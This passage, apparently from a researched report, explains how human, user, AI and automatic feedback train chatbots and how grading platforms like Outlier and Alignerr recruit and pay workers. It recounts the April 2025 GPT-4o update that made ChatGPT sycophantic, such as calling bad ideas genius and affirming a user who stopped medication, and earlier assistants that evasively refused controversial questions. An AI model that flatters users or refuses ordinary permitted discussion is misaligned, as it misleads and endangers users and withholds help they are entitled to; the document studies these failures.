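Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text. Their contractors compared short summaries of Reddit posts, and the published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their lead. After a correction for length, people still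 preferred the largest one, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the posters' own summaries about 65% of the time. Labeling took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the largest model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

A summary has a fairly clear purpose, but users may ask a general assistant for anything. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened them with a test that partly measured how well they spotted harmful responses. Most prompts came from customers who had used earlier versions of the model on an OpenAI test page, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on their data. The engineers took at most 200 prompts from each customer and filtered the training prompts for personal information.

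The contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's responses to about 33,000. OpenAI used both datasets to train three sizes of GPT-3, its main language model at the time. Contractors then compared the trained models' responses to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training.

Graders preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples to help it follow instructions. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3, in 21% of responses against 41%, on tasks where the prompt contained all the information needed.

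GPT-3 had learned to continue text, but customers wanted it to follow instructions. A few tens of thousands of human judgements were enough to change how the model used abilities it already had, so the comparison doesn't show that the small model knew more than one over 100 times as large. Some of the improvement came from training GPT-3 to imitate the example responses, before any reinforcement learning.

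Contractors both supplied the training data and judged the result, so InstructGPT might have learned to please those particular people. To check, OpenAI hired other contractors who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts also came from people already using InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

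After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The engineers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because it cared most about these. The reward model had therefore learned from a somewhat different standard than the one used to judge the chatbot.

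### Other uses of grades

A company can use grades without training a reward model by keeping the responses that graders liked best and training the chatbot to imitate them, as it would with examples written by people. This is simple, but the chatbot never learns what was wrong with the other responses. When Rafailov and colleagues tried this method on Reddit summaries, it did not significantly improve on the model they started with.

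Grades also help a company decide whether a new version is good enough to release. Graders compare responses from the old and new versions, and the company counts how often each one wins. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which a model trained with RLHF won 16 comparisons for every 9 it lost against the same model before RLHF. Smaller improvements take many more grades to detect. If a new version wins 52% of the time, the company needs about 2,500 independent comparisons for the lead over an even split to reach twice the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation).

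InstructGPT's contractors used a 1-to-7 scale, like the one reported for Project Lily, to evaluate finished models. They also answered yes-or-no questions about problems such as invented facts and harmful advice. Their rankings were used to train the reward model. Scores can also be used in training, as when Apple trained its reward model on both comparisons and grades of single responses.

Companies also use human grades to test automatic graders. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments of summaries with people's before relying on them. In the comparison between DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 67% of the time, and two human judges agreed with each other 65% of the time. When GPT-4's instructions did not mention conciseness, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Apple's engineers adjusted the instructions for an automatic grader until its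 results matched human evaluations well, which let them test new versions more quickly.

Such checks can show that an automatic grader is too generous. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used four AI judges to compare a newly trained model with its earlier version. By majority vote, the judges gave the new model 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses. Human graders also favored the new model, but gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses, and called the rest, about four in ten comparisons, ties. The test was small and the graders weren't experts, so it is better evidence that the model improved than of how much it improved.

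### Where human comparisons fit now

In technical reports from 2025 and 2026, human comparisons make up a smaller share of post-training than they did in InstructGPT. Most of these reports describe models that anyone can download, so they are only indirect evidence about ChatGPT or Claude.

Apple's 2025 recipe is the closest to the old one. The company collected many human preferences about text and images, trained a reward model on them, and used it to improve general qualities such as helpfulness. For mathematics, a program checks whether the final answer is right, so graders don't need to judge which of two solutions seems better. Graders are still needed for questions whose answers can't be checked this way, including most of the advice and conversation in ordinary chats.

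Nvidia's recent models are still trained with RLHF, but with a different kind of reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before judging a response. Nvidia trained it on two existing collections of human preferences and some artificial safety data. Its engineers cite several studies in which such reward models judged unfamiliar responses more reliably than Bradley-Terry models, and so were harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same collections, so one group's judgements can influence several models those people never saw. The recipe also gives a bonus to concise responses of good quality, which counteracts the old tendency towards long responses.

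*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which produces a single number, saying it needs extensive human labelling. For tasks that a rule can't check, the chatbot model itself judges responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Training improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek says this works better and needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

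A stage called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) may now involve no new human grades. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes its prompts from a public dataset in which people had marked the better of two responses, but its reinforcement learning doesn't use those marks. All the rewards come from another team's publicly released reward model. Any human judgement in the rewards comes from that model's training data, and the people who gave those judgements never saw the responses the model now scores.

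## Why pay people when users and AI can also grade?

Paid graders are slow and expensive, and companies have three other ways to judge responses. Users rate responses for free, AI models can compare them for a few cents, and programs can check some answers in mathematics and code. These methods measure different things, so a response can score well on one and badly on another.

| Source | What it measures | Cost | What it gets wrong |
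|---|---|---|---|
| Paid graders | How well a response meets the grading guide, in the opinion of someone other than the user | Wages, training and checking | Errors outside the grader's knowledge; guesses about what the user wanted |
| Users' ratings | Whether the user liked the response at the time | Almost nothing | Flattery and confident mistakes can both earn a thumbs-up |
| AI feedback | How well a response fits written instructions, as a model interprets them | A few cents or less per comparison | The same bias recurs across thousands of comparisons |
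| Automatic checks | Whether an answer matches a known one, or code passes its tests | Very little once someone has written the answer or the tests | Anything the check doesn't cover |

### Users' ratings and the GPT-4o update

Users know what they meant, which a grader has to guess. ChatGPT also had 500 million users a week in spring 2025, so their clicks could supply far more ratings than any team of graders. But a click records a first reaction. The angry tenant in the invented example could give a response a thumbs-up before the landlord had read the text. The tenant would also have no reason to doubt a wrong legal deadline.

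In April 2025, OpenAI learned what can happen when these ratings count for too much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account. GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had already received five major updates. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model's responses using several signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked them, and engineers chose how much each signal counted.

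The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This made sense because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores response A, the calm reply to the tenant, 1 point above response D, which called the landlord a thief, while users' ratings put D 2 points above A. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, A leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If they make up two-fifths, D leads by 0.2, and training pushes the chatbot towards D even though the primary signal still scores A higher.

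OpenAI blames the clicks only in part. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats, and OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a simpler explanation, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

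Their investigation also describes how the update got through testing. Engineers made many candidate versions and picked a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which different users get different versions without choosing between them. According to four employees, users preferred the responses from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily.

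OpenAI then sent HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A team member told the reporters that HH felt off because it tried too hard to prolong chats and affirmed users in exaggerated terms.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but if the employees are right, OpenAI had much less excuse for missing the warning. Its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and its other tests generally looked good. OpenAI released the model because users had liked it, and later called this "the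 wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. ChatGPT told one user that their mock proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe" "has potential". The software developer Simon Willison collected another example, in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". Other responses were dangerous. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), one user reported that ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth after they told it they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

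Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began withdrawing the update, which took about a day. The version it restored, from late March, was also somewhat sycophantic, and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained about. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

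Human feedback both caused the problem and revealed it. Users' clicks fed the new reward signal and pushed the model towards flattery, and users in the A/B test approved of the result. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong, but the company overruled them. After the release, users' public complaints made the fault impossible to ignore.

The episode doesn't directly test the work of contract graders, whom OpenAI doesn't mention in its explanation. If their judgments were part of the primary reward signal, they helped restrain sycophancy, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what that signal contained. The episode does support having someone other than the user judge the response. A user who is told that their business idea is brilliant can't see that the chatbot is telling everyone else the same thing. The expert testers could compare many conversations, and they knew OpenAI's written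 rules for the model, which discourage sycophancy.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first, shorter explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

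OpenAI was still under pressure to please users after it replaced GPT-4o in August with GPT-5, which was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### AI feedback

A company can also ask a language model which response is better. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential version of this method, which Anthropic developed partly to fix a problem that human graders had caused. In the company's earlier work, graders had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

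The researchers replaced the human verdicts on harm with a "constitution" of about ten written principles. Training had two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful responded to harmful requests. The researchers told it to criticise its own response according to a principle, and then to rewrite the response. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it first named an app for the purpose, then produced a revision that explained why this would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeated this with principles drawn at random, and trained a model to imitate the final versions.
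2. The new model produced pairs of responses to harmful requests. An AI model chose the better response in each pair according to a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning.

People who compared the finished assistants found the one trained on AI verdicts about harm less harmful than those trained on human verdicts, at a given level of helpfulness. The researchers had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so the comparison partly tested whether the method had fixed evasiveness, as it was designed to do. The method is also easier to review, because anyone can read its ten principles, while tens of thousands of separate verdicts are too many to read usefully. If the company changes a principle, it can produce new AI verdicts without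 hiring people to grade everything again. But people still supplied all the comparisons for helpfulness.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI feedback directly. At Google, they trained some models on human comparisons and others on comparisons made by a larger model. The order of two responses could affect the larger model's choice, so the researchers showed it each pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the results. Human evaluators then judged the trained models:

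| Task | Trained on human feedback | Trained on AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Responses judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that, at 2023 prices, a comparison cost about 67 cents when made by a person and 6 cents when made by a model. 100,000 comparisons would therefore cost about $67,000 with people and $6,000 with a model. A large company can afford either, so speed may matter more than the saving. The estimate excludes the cost of training graders and setting up the AI system.

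In the study, reward models trained on AI feedback predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human feedback (68% against 76% for helpfulness), yet they produced chatbots that people liked just as much. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its usefulness, which ultimately depends on whether people like the finished chatbot.

More recent research has focused on how AI graders differ from people. If a human grader misreads a question, the next grader probably won't make the same mistake, and with enough grades many such errors cancel out. But a model that overrates long answers will do so in every batch. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of bias can cause trouble even when an AI grader matches people on average. Suppose the grader is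 too generous to long answers about relationships and too harsh on long answers about code. The two errors may balance in a general sample, but if engineers then collect mostly relationship questions, the grades will be too generous overall.

Du and colleagues accounted for this problem when choosing which comparisons to collect. They tested their method with 17 AI graders on a public collection of people's votes between chatbots. It reduced a measure of the loss from wrongly estimated preferences by 29% compared with a similar method that ignored the problem when choosing comparisons. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) likewise found that correcting for AI graders' bias works better than simply mixing their verdicts with human ones. Both methods need some trusted human verdicts to measure the bias.

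AI graders can also seem better than they are. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people and a model both marked up language that was demeaning to disabled people. Their accuracy was similar, but 43.9% of readers preferred the model's work and 23.4% preferred the human's, apparently because of the model's style and structure. A company that chose graders by how well they explained their scores might choose the model even if it was no more accurate.

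### Dividing the work

If models handle easy comparisons well, a company could reserve its graders for the hard ones. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried this at Microsoft. GPT-4o first labelled every comparison, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They then checked how strongly the reward model's scores supported each label. A label with strong support fitted the general pattern and was probably right. Most of the human effort went to comparisons where the scores supported the label only weakly or contradicted it, which suggested a mistake. The researchers retrained the reward model on the corrected data and repeated the process.

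On a set of conversations with an assistant, GPT-4o's labels alone gave 74.7% accuracy in predicting people's choices. Adding human labels for 6% of the data raised this to 89.6%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen comparisons helped very little, as did repeating the process with no human labels. After a final round of labelling, a chatbot trained on the mixed data beat its starting version in 58.1% of comparisons, against 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels. An AI model judged that test, so the comparison with human labels is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy.

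*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined human and AI labelling on a much larger scale, starting with 40 million comparisons from public sources. People carefully verified a small set, AI models labelled more using similar human-verified examples as a guide, and an automatic process filtered the rest. This left 26 million comparisons for training reward models.

The researchers also measured what people had added in the first round. Filtering new data with AI models alone raised the reward model's average test score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. A separate experiment compared ways of organising the human work, from a starting score of 71.0:

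| How people graded | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| They saw only the conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| They also had written criteria for each comparison | 1.1 |
| They followed a full procedure with search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

The gain of 0.4 could be chance, since the three batches of data had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. So showing a person two responses was not enough. People helped most when they could look up facts, and have an AI assistant run code, before deciding themselves. OpenAI's ban on AI use by its contractors ensures that a grade comes from a person, but it may also deprive that person of tools that would improve the grade. OpenAI might reasonably accept this for judgements of warmth or condescension, where there is little to look up.

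AI labels can also be accurate on average but inaccurate for some people. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a model to predict many individuals' preferences from their profiles, and found that its accuracy varied from person to person. They then obtained true labels for 20% of the comparisons, giving priority to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the model predicted poorly. This closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The training preferences were synthetic, so the experiment was more a test of how to allocate true labels than of human graders.

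*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with real people, was less encouraging. It gave 416 people 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a statement was true or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The questions were chosen because models found them hard, so the scores don't show how well AI grades ordinary chats. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups were right and the model wrong on 12.7%, so someone who always knew which to trust would have reached 78.0%.

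In practice, the researchers couldn't work out when to trust people and when to trust the model. They tried 260 combinations of data and settings, mostly using the model's confidence to decide when to take the human answer. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using only people or only the model, whichever did better. Showing people the model's suggestions did not solve the problem either. With one form of help, people's accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

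These results don't necessarily contradict Xu and colleagues' success in sending hard comparisons to people, because the two studies define a right answer differently. Xu and colleagues were trying to reproduce human labels, so the human label was correct by definition and asking a person always fixed an error. Shi and colleagues had separate reference answers, and people often got those wrong. Grading involves both situations. Whether a reply is too cold for its readers depends on what people think, but asking a grader whether a tenant has fourteen days or thirty to reclaim a deposit won't help if the grader doesn't know the law.

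### Automatic checks

A program can grade some responses without anyone's opinion. For a mathematics problem, it can compare the chatbot's final answer with the known one. For code, it can run unit tests, which supply an input and check the output. Training the chatbot with these results as rewards is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the method as replacing subjective preferences with rewards that anyone can check from outside.

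Flattery doesn't raise a chatbot's score on automatic checks, and the checks cost almost nothing to repeat a million times. But they cover only what the programmer decided to check. If a check looks only at the final number, it will pass a solution with two mistakes that cancel out. A program for splitting a restaurant bill can pass every test and still fail for a party of one if nobody tested that case.

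Tone, tact and advice are much harder to check because there is no answer to compare a response with, and two quite different responses might both be good. A program can easily count emojis or find the phrase "as a chef", but it can't look up whether three sentences of sympathy are too many for someone whose dog has just died. Liu and colleagues note that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, which is why they built a reward model.

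Some advice mixes the two. A program with access to housing law could check the deadline in the reply to the tenant if it knew where the tenant lived, but it could not tell whether the suggested text was firm enough to work without starting a fight.

### Why companies want real prompts

Whether contractors, users or AI do the grading, someone has to choose the conversations. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode gives one reason to use real ones. The company admitted that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it hadn't seen a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Contractors who write prompts to order will cover the uses a company already has in mind, but they are less likely to reveal new ones, such as users asking for advice about their marriages.

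Real users also have past chats, and in some cases ChatGPT's memory of them made its sycophancy worse. A newly invented prompt would not show this. Cox reported that Project Lily's graders sometimes see a summary of the user's history, which should help them notice when a response draws on that history to pander to the user.

The mix of conversations also affects AI graders. If a company checked its AI graders on invented prompts and then used them on real ones, it could run into the problem Du and colleagues describe, in which errors stop cancelling out when the sample changes.

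A company can learn some of this without having people read users' chats. Willison quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy when people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These percentages depend on what the classifier, itself an AI model, labels as sycophancy. Contractors could then write more prompts about spirituality and relationships. This would protect users' privacy better, though the prompts would still lack the odd details of real ones.

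The case for real prompts is plausible, but it rests mostly on reasoning like this. To test it directly, researchers could train one chatbot on grades of real conversations and another on the same number of grades of invented conversations, then compare them on new users' questions. The difference would show how much quality a company loses by not using its users' chats.

### Is human grading still needed?

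The best evidence against paying large numbers of graders is that chatbots trained on AI feedback have performed as well as those trained on human feedback, at least for summaries and ordinary helpfulness. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) adds a little support, since its human evaluators and an AI grader agreed on which model was better in all six comparisons. DeepSeek uses the chatbot itself as a grader, with very few human annotations, which suggests that at least one major developer no longer finds mass human grading worth the money. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4o, which did the labelling for Xu and colleagues, so a current model could probably beat the 74.7% it achieved.

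But almost all of these studies still relied on people. Lee and colleagues needed about 18,000 ratings from human evaluators to show that AI feedback worked. Liu and colleagues got almost no benefit from AI filtering until they gave the models human-verified examples to follow. Shi and colleagues found that errors overlapped more between two models than between a person and a model, so a second AI grader is a poor replacement for a person. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that the company's other tests had missed.

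The evidence therefore supports the need for a fairly small amount of careful human grading to set the standard, measure the bias of AI graders and judge the finished chatbot. The evidence for having people grade every comparison is much weaker. A company might still do it to learn about a new kind of conversation, or because it doesn't yet trust its AI graders.

If a program can check the arithmetic and a model can spot the emoji, the remaining comparisons will more often need someone who knows tax law or medicine. Demand should then shift from general graders to specialists. Xu and colleagues give another reason for this shift. When a company adapts a model to a customer's private documents, the customer's own experts may be the only people allowed to see all of them.

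Graders may also write criteria instead of giving scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes how AI feedback has grown from simple comparisons into scoring against written rubrics, which extends reinforcement learning to subjects without checkable answers. For the tenant's request, a rubric might award points for a message that is ready to send and deduct them for threats, invented experiences, or a legal deadline given without asking where the tenant lives. A housing lawyer could write the criterion about deadlines once, and a model could apply it to every similar conversation. However, a mistake in the rubric would affect every response the model scores with it, while a grader who wrongly penalises one response affects only one comparison.

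## How do Outlier, Alignerr and similar platforms recruit and manage graders?

OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022 with the help of about 40 contractors. Today, a company that wants responses graded can pay a data company, which recruits freelancers through its own website, called a contributor platform. Outlier, one of the largest, has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, published by the Vienna privacy group noyb in October 2026. That figure may include many people who signed up but do little work. The Guardian reported in April 2026 that a law firm representing such workers estimates that hundreds of thousands of people work for such platforms worldwide.

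### From AI company to freelancer

Scale AI, an American data company, runs Outlier. Labelbox, which sells software for labelling data, runs Alignerr. An AI company pays the data company, which pays the freelancers. The freelancers sign up with the platform and may never have contact with the AI company. They often aren't told which company it is, according to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*.

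Alignerr sometimes hires people through another intermediary, the freelance site Upwork. It warns these workers that Upwork handles their final payment but has no information about a project's pay or hours. Through a service described in Labelbox's *Alignerr Connect*, an AI company can also search graders' profiles itself, pick the people it wants and have them work with the company's own tools.

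Other suppliers work in broadly the same way. Mercor hired two of the contractors on OpenAI projects whom Cox interviewed. Surge AI recruits through a platform called DataAnnotation. Google gets some of its raters from GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company that works more like a conventional employer than a freelance task website. Jobs at GlobalLogic are not necessarily more secure. In September 2025, Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who had evaluated Google's AI products through the company had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions.

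Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025 for $14.8 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. Meta also hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its own AI work, the news agency AFP reported. Several of Scale's other customers compete with Meta, and a grading project reveals quite a lot about a customer. The prompts show what it is working on, the grading guide shows how it wants its chatbot to behave, and the low scores show where an unreleased model is weak. Owning 49% of Scale doesn't by itself let Meta see any of this, but Meta's rivals have to trust Scale to keep their work separate.

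Reuters reported at the time that within days of the deal, Google, then Scale's largest customer, was planning to cut ties. How many other customers left is less clear. In October 2026, noyb still listed Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic as Scale customers, but it relied partly on press articles, so the list may include former customers. The legal complaints it filed that month name only Meta, OpenAI and xAI as clients.

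### Applying to Outlier

An older advertisement that Outlier placed on a university careers site offered technical writers up to $30 an hour, with no set hours and the freedom to work from anywhere. Some workers remember social media campaigns that promised $30 to $40 an hour.

The student uploads a CV and links a LinkedIn profile. Outlier's software picks out skills from the CV, compares them with LinkedIn, and may also check a GitHub account, a Google Scholar page or an academic email address. Outlier's guide for applicants allows 10 to 15 minutes for this (Outlier, 2025). The student then chooses which skills to claim. The engineer who built the system advises claiming ten at most, because short video assessments will test them. Terminal, one of Outlier's recruiting partners, describes the test in its *Outlier FAQs* as a timed session of about 20 minutes, with the camera and microphone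 on, that mixes questions about past work with short spoken and written tasks.

The student then verifies their identity by photographing an official document for Persona, a verification company, and waits up to two days for the result. Outlier accepts only adults, and the document must come from the country where the student works.

The student now has an account but hasn't earned anything. Outlier's *Frequently asked questions* divides the process into three stages and mentions earning only in the last. Before that, the student must read a project's guidelines and complete assessment tasks. Some of this time may be paid, since Outlier's job pages mention lower rates during some onboarding periods, according to HumanitApp's *Outlier review*. But some workers interviewed for The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* had to sit repeated unpaid interviews with an AI system to get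 certain assignments, and several suspected that the recordings then became training data.

Once students qualify, the software shows them projects that match their verified skills. Outlier advertises a "performance snowball effect", in which early success leads to a higher ranking and better projects. A grader who starts badly presumably falls behind in the same way, though the company doesn't discuss this. Outlier promises that turning down a project will not reduce the number of later offers.

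The best account of what happens next comes from a report that two European research groups, DiPLab and Reversing.Works, published on 15 October 2026, based on interviews with 35 Outlier workers in Europe. In *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, Carrer (2026) summarises the report's findings for the Italian news site IrpiMedia and adds the story of Clara, a pseudonymous worker who spent two years on the platform. Outlier releases tasks in batches that many people can see at once, and a worker has to click on a task to claim it. When a batch runs out, workers don't know when the next will arrive, and Outlier doesn't pay them for the wait.

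Interviewees said they usually had about twenty minutes for a task, and that going over the limit halved their pay. Clara hurried through each task so that other workers wouldn't take the next one. Workers who wanted a steady income had to be at their computers when a batch appeared, and they couldn't know when that would be, although Outlier calls the schedule "completely flexible" and nobody ordered Clara to log on.

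Outlier pays every Tuesday for the week that ended Monday night. Graders can see the rate before starting a project, but the number of paid hours is much less predictable.

### Applying to Alignerr

Applicants to Alignerr sign in with a Google account, upload a CV, confirm a phone number and go through the same kind of Persona check. Alignerr then arranges an interview with Zara, an AI interviewer, which takes about 15 minutes and can be in the applicant's preferred language. Applicants may not use AI tools or any other help during the interview.

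Some applicants also take tests in a language or a specialist subject. According to Real Ways to Earn Money Online's *Alignerr Review*, workers complain that even a score of 95% can count as a fail and permanently shut someone out of a role. This is weak evidence because the site relies on other people's online reviews.

Labelbox tells customers that Alignerr accepts only 3% of applicants, a lower rate than Harvard's. It also calls the people it accepts "the top 3% of data talent", but the acceptance rate doesn't prove they are exceptional, because a website that anyone can apply to in a few minutes will attract many unsuitable applicants.

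If accepted by Alignerr, the translator signs a contract, connects a payment account and installs a time-tracking program called Hubstaff. The translator also joins a Discord server for messages about projects and gets access to Labelbox's software, where the grading takes place. Newcomers may see no projects at first, which Alignerr tells them is "completely normal". It says elsewhere that this is because training runs in cycles. Its customers collect new data, train the model on it, and then work out what data they need next.

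Alignerr emails the translator the details and pay rate of suitable projects, which the translator can accept or decline. Workers can also apply for up to three advertised jobs at a time. Labelbox's older *Alignerr FAQs* says that some people worked five to ten hours a week and others up to 40. It also says that when deadlines are tight, tasks may go to whoever claims them first, as they do on Outlier.

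Workers can see their own ratings on a dashboard. Customers of Alignerr Connect, which workers can join or refuse when they sign up, can see much more. They can read the transcript of a worker's interview with Zara and look up the worker's test scores, speed and how often their earlier work needed redoing.

### Checks, pay and removal

Alignerr pays workers by the hour, by the task or by the number of messages in a conversation, depending on the project. On most task-based projects, it pays for a task once the task has passed review. On some projects, it pays only for tasks that reviewers mark as "accepted", so graders earn nothing for a task that passes review but isn't accepted.

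Alignerr pays checkers by the hour on every project, so unlike graders on task-based projects, they earn more when they spend longer on a difficult case. If a checker wrongly rejects an hour of a grader's work on one of the stricter projects, the grader loses pay but the checker still gets the hourly rate.

Mercor has a more generous rule. According to Mercor's *All work paid*, a grader whose work falls short gets specific feedback and a chance to correct it. If the second attempt is still poor, Mercor may end the assignment, but it pays for all time genuinely spent on the project. It withholds pay for fraud, spam and hours logged while doing something else.

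Dishonest workers paid by the hour can leave the timer running while they aren't working, so platforms monitor them. Contractors at Mercor start and stop a timer in an app, according to Mercor's *Use Insightful*. When people work outside Labelbox's own software, Alignerr uses a browser extension that records their hours and takes screenshots, according to its *Log time for external projects*.

Some Alignerr workers say that they lost their accounts without explanation shortly before a payment was due, and that customer support called the decision final. The review site that relays these complaints doesn't include Alignerr's reasons or any figures on how often this happens.

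Companies sometimes have a reason to withhold explanations. Cox obtained instructions for checkers on OpenAI projects that forbid them to tell graders why they suspect them of using AI, because this would make it easier to hide. Mercor says it removes people once it has confirmed that they broke the rule against using AI. Secrecy may help to catch cheats, but it leaves an honest grader under suspicion with no specific accusation to answer. One contractor, who admitted using AI, showed Cox what they said was a termination letter, which mentioned only problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

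### What the work pays

Outlier publishes no standard rates, but says that pay depends on expertise, the difficulty of the project and where the worker lives. The nearest thing to a current range is in *Outlier AI*, an undated profile on the job board aitrainer.work, which gives $15 to $55 an hour and an average of $22. Specialists in coding and mathematics can get $40 to $55. The profile gives no separate range for generalists, but the average suggests that most listed work pays nearer the bottom of the overall range.

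The higher pay for specialists fits a shift in demand as AI graders improve. AFP reports that as models improve, companies need people who can judge answers in mathematics, chemistry or less common languages. Most data workers still live in low-wage countries. They are usually between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education.

An hourly rate can be misleading when many of the hours are unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South, which found that they spent 22.7 hours a week on their platform and were paid for 14.8. If the same proportion applied to someone earning Outlier's average of $22 an hour, the real rate would be about $14. The study wasn't about Outlier, and conditions may have changed since. *Ghost workers machine*, a report by the American union CWA, notes that researchers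 know less about data workers in the United States.

DiPLab's interviews also suggest that advertised rates are a poor guide to what workers earn. Carrer reports an average income of about €1,200 a month, 30% below the local cost of living, which means few of these workers could have lived on Outlier alone. Most had degrees and lived in expensive countries. A shortage of work may explain some of the gap between rates and income, since someone earning €30 an hour would need only 40 paid hours to reach €1,200. The average could also include students who wanted just a few hours a week.

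After the Dutch research group SOMO described a pattern of low pay and insecurity among data workers, Scale replied that platforms offer "flexible, on-demand earning opportunities" to people who choose when and how much to work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*. Flexibility helps a student who needs money before the end of the month, as Clara did, but it does little for someone who wants to work 40 hours and can find only 15.

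### The lawsuits in the United States

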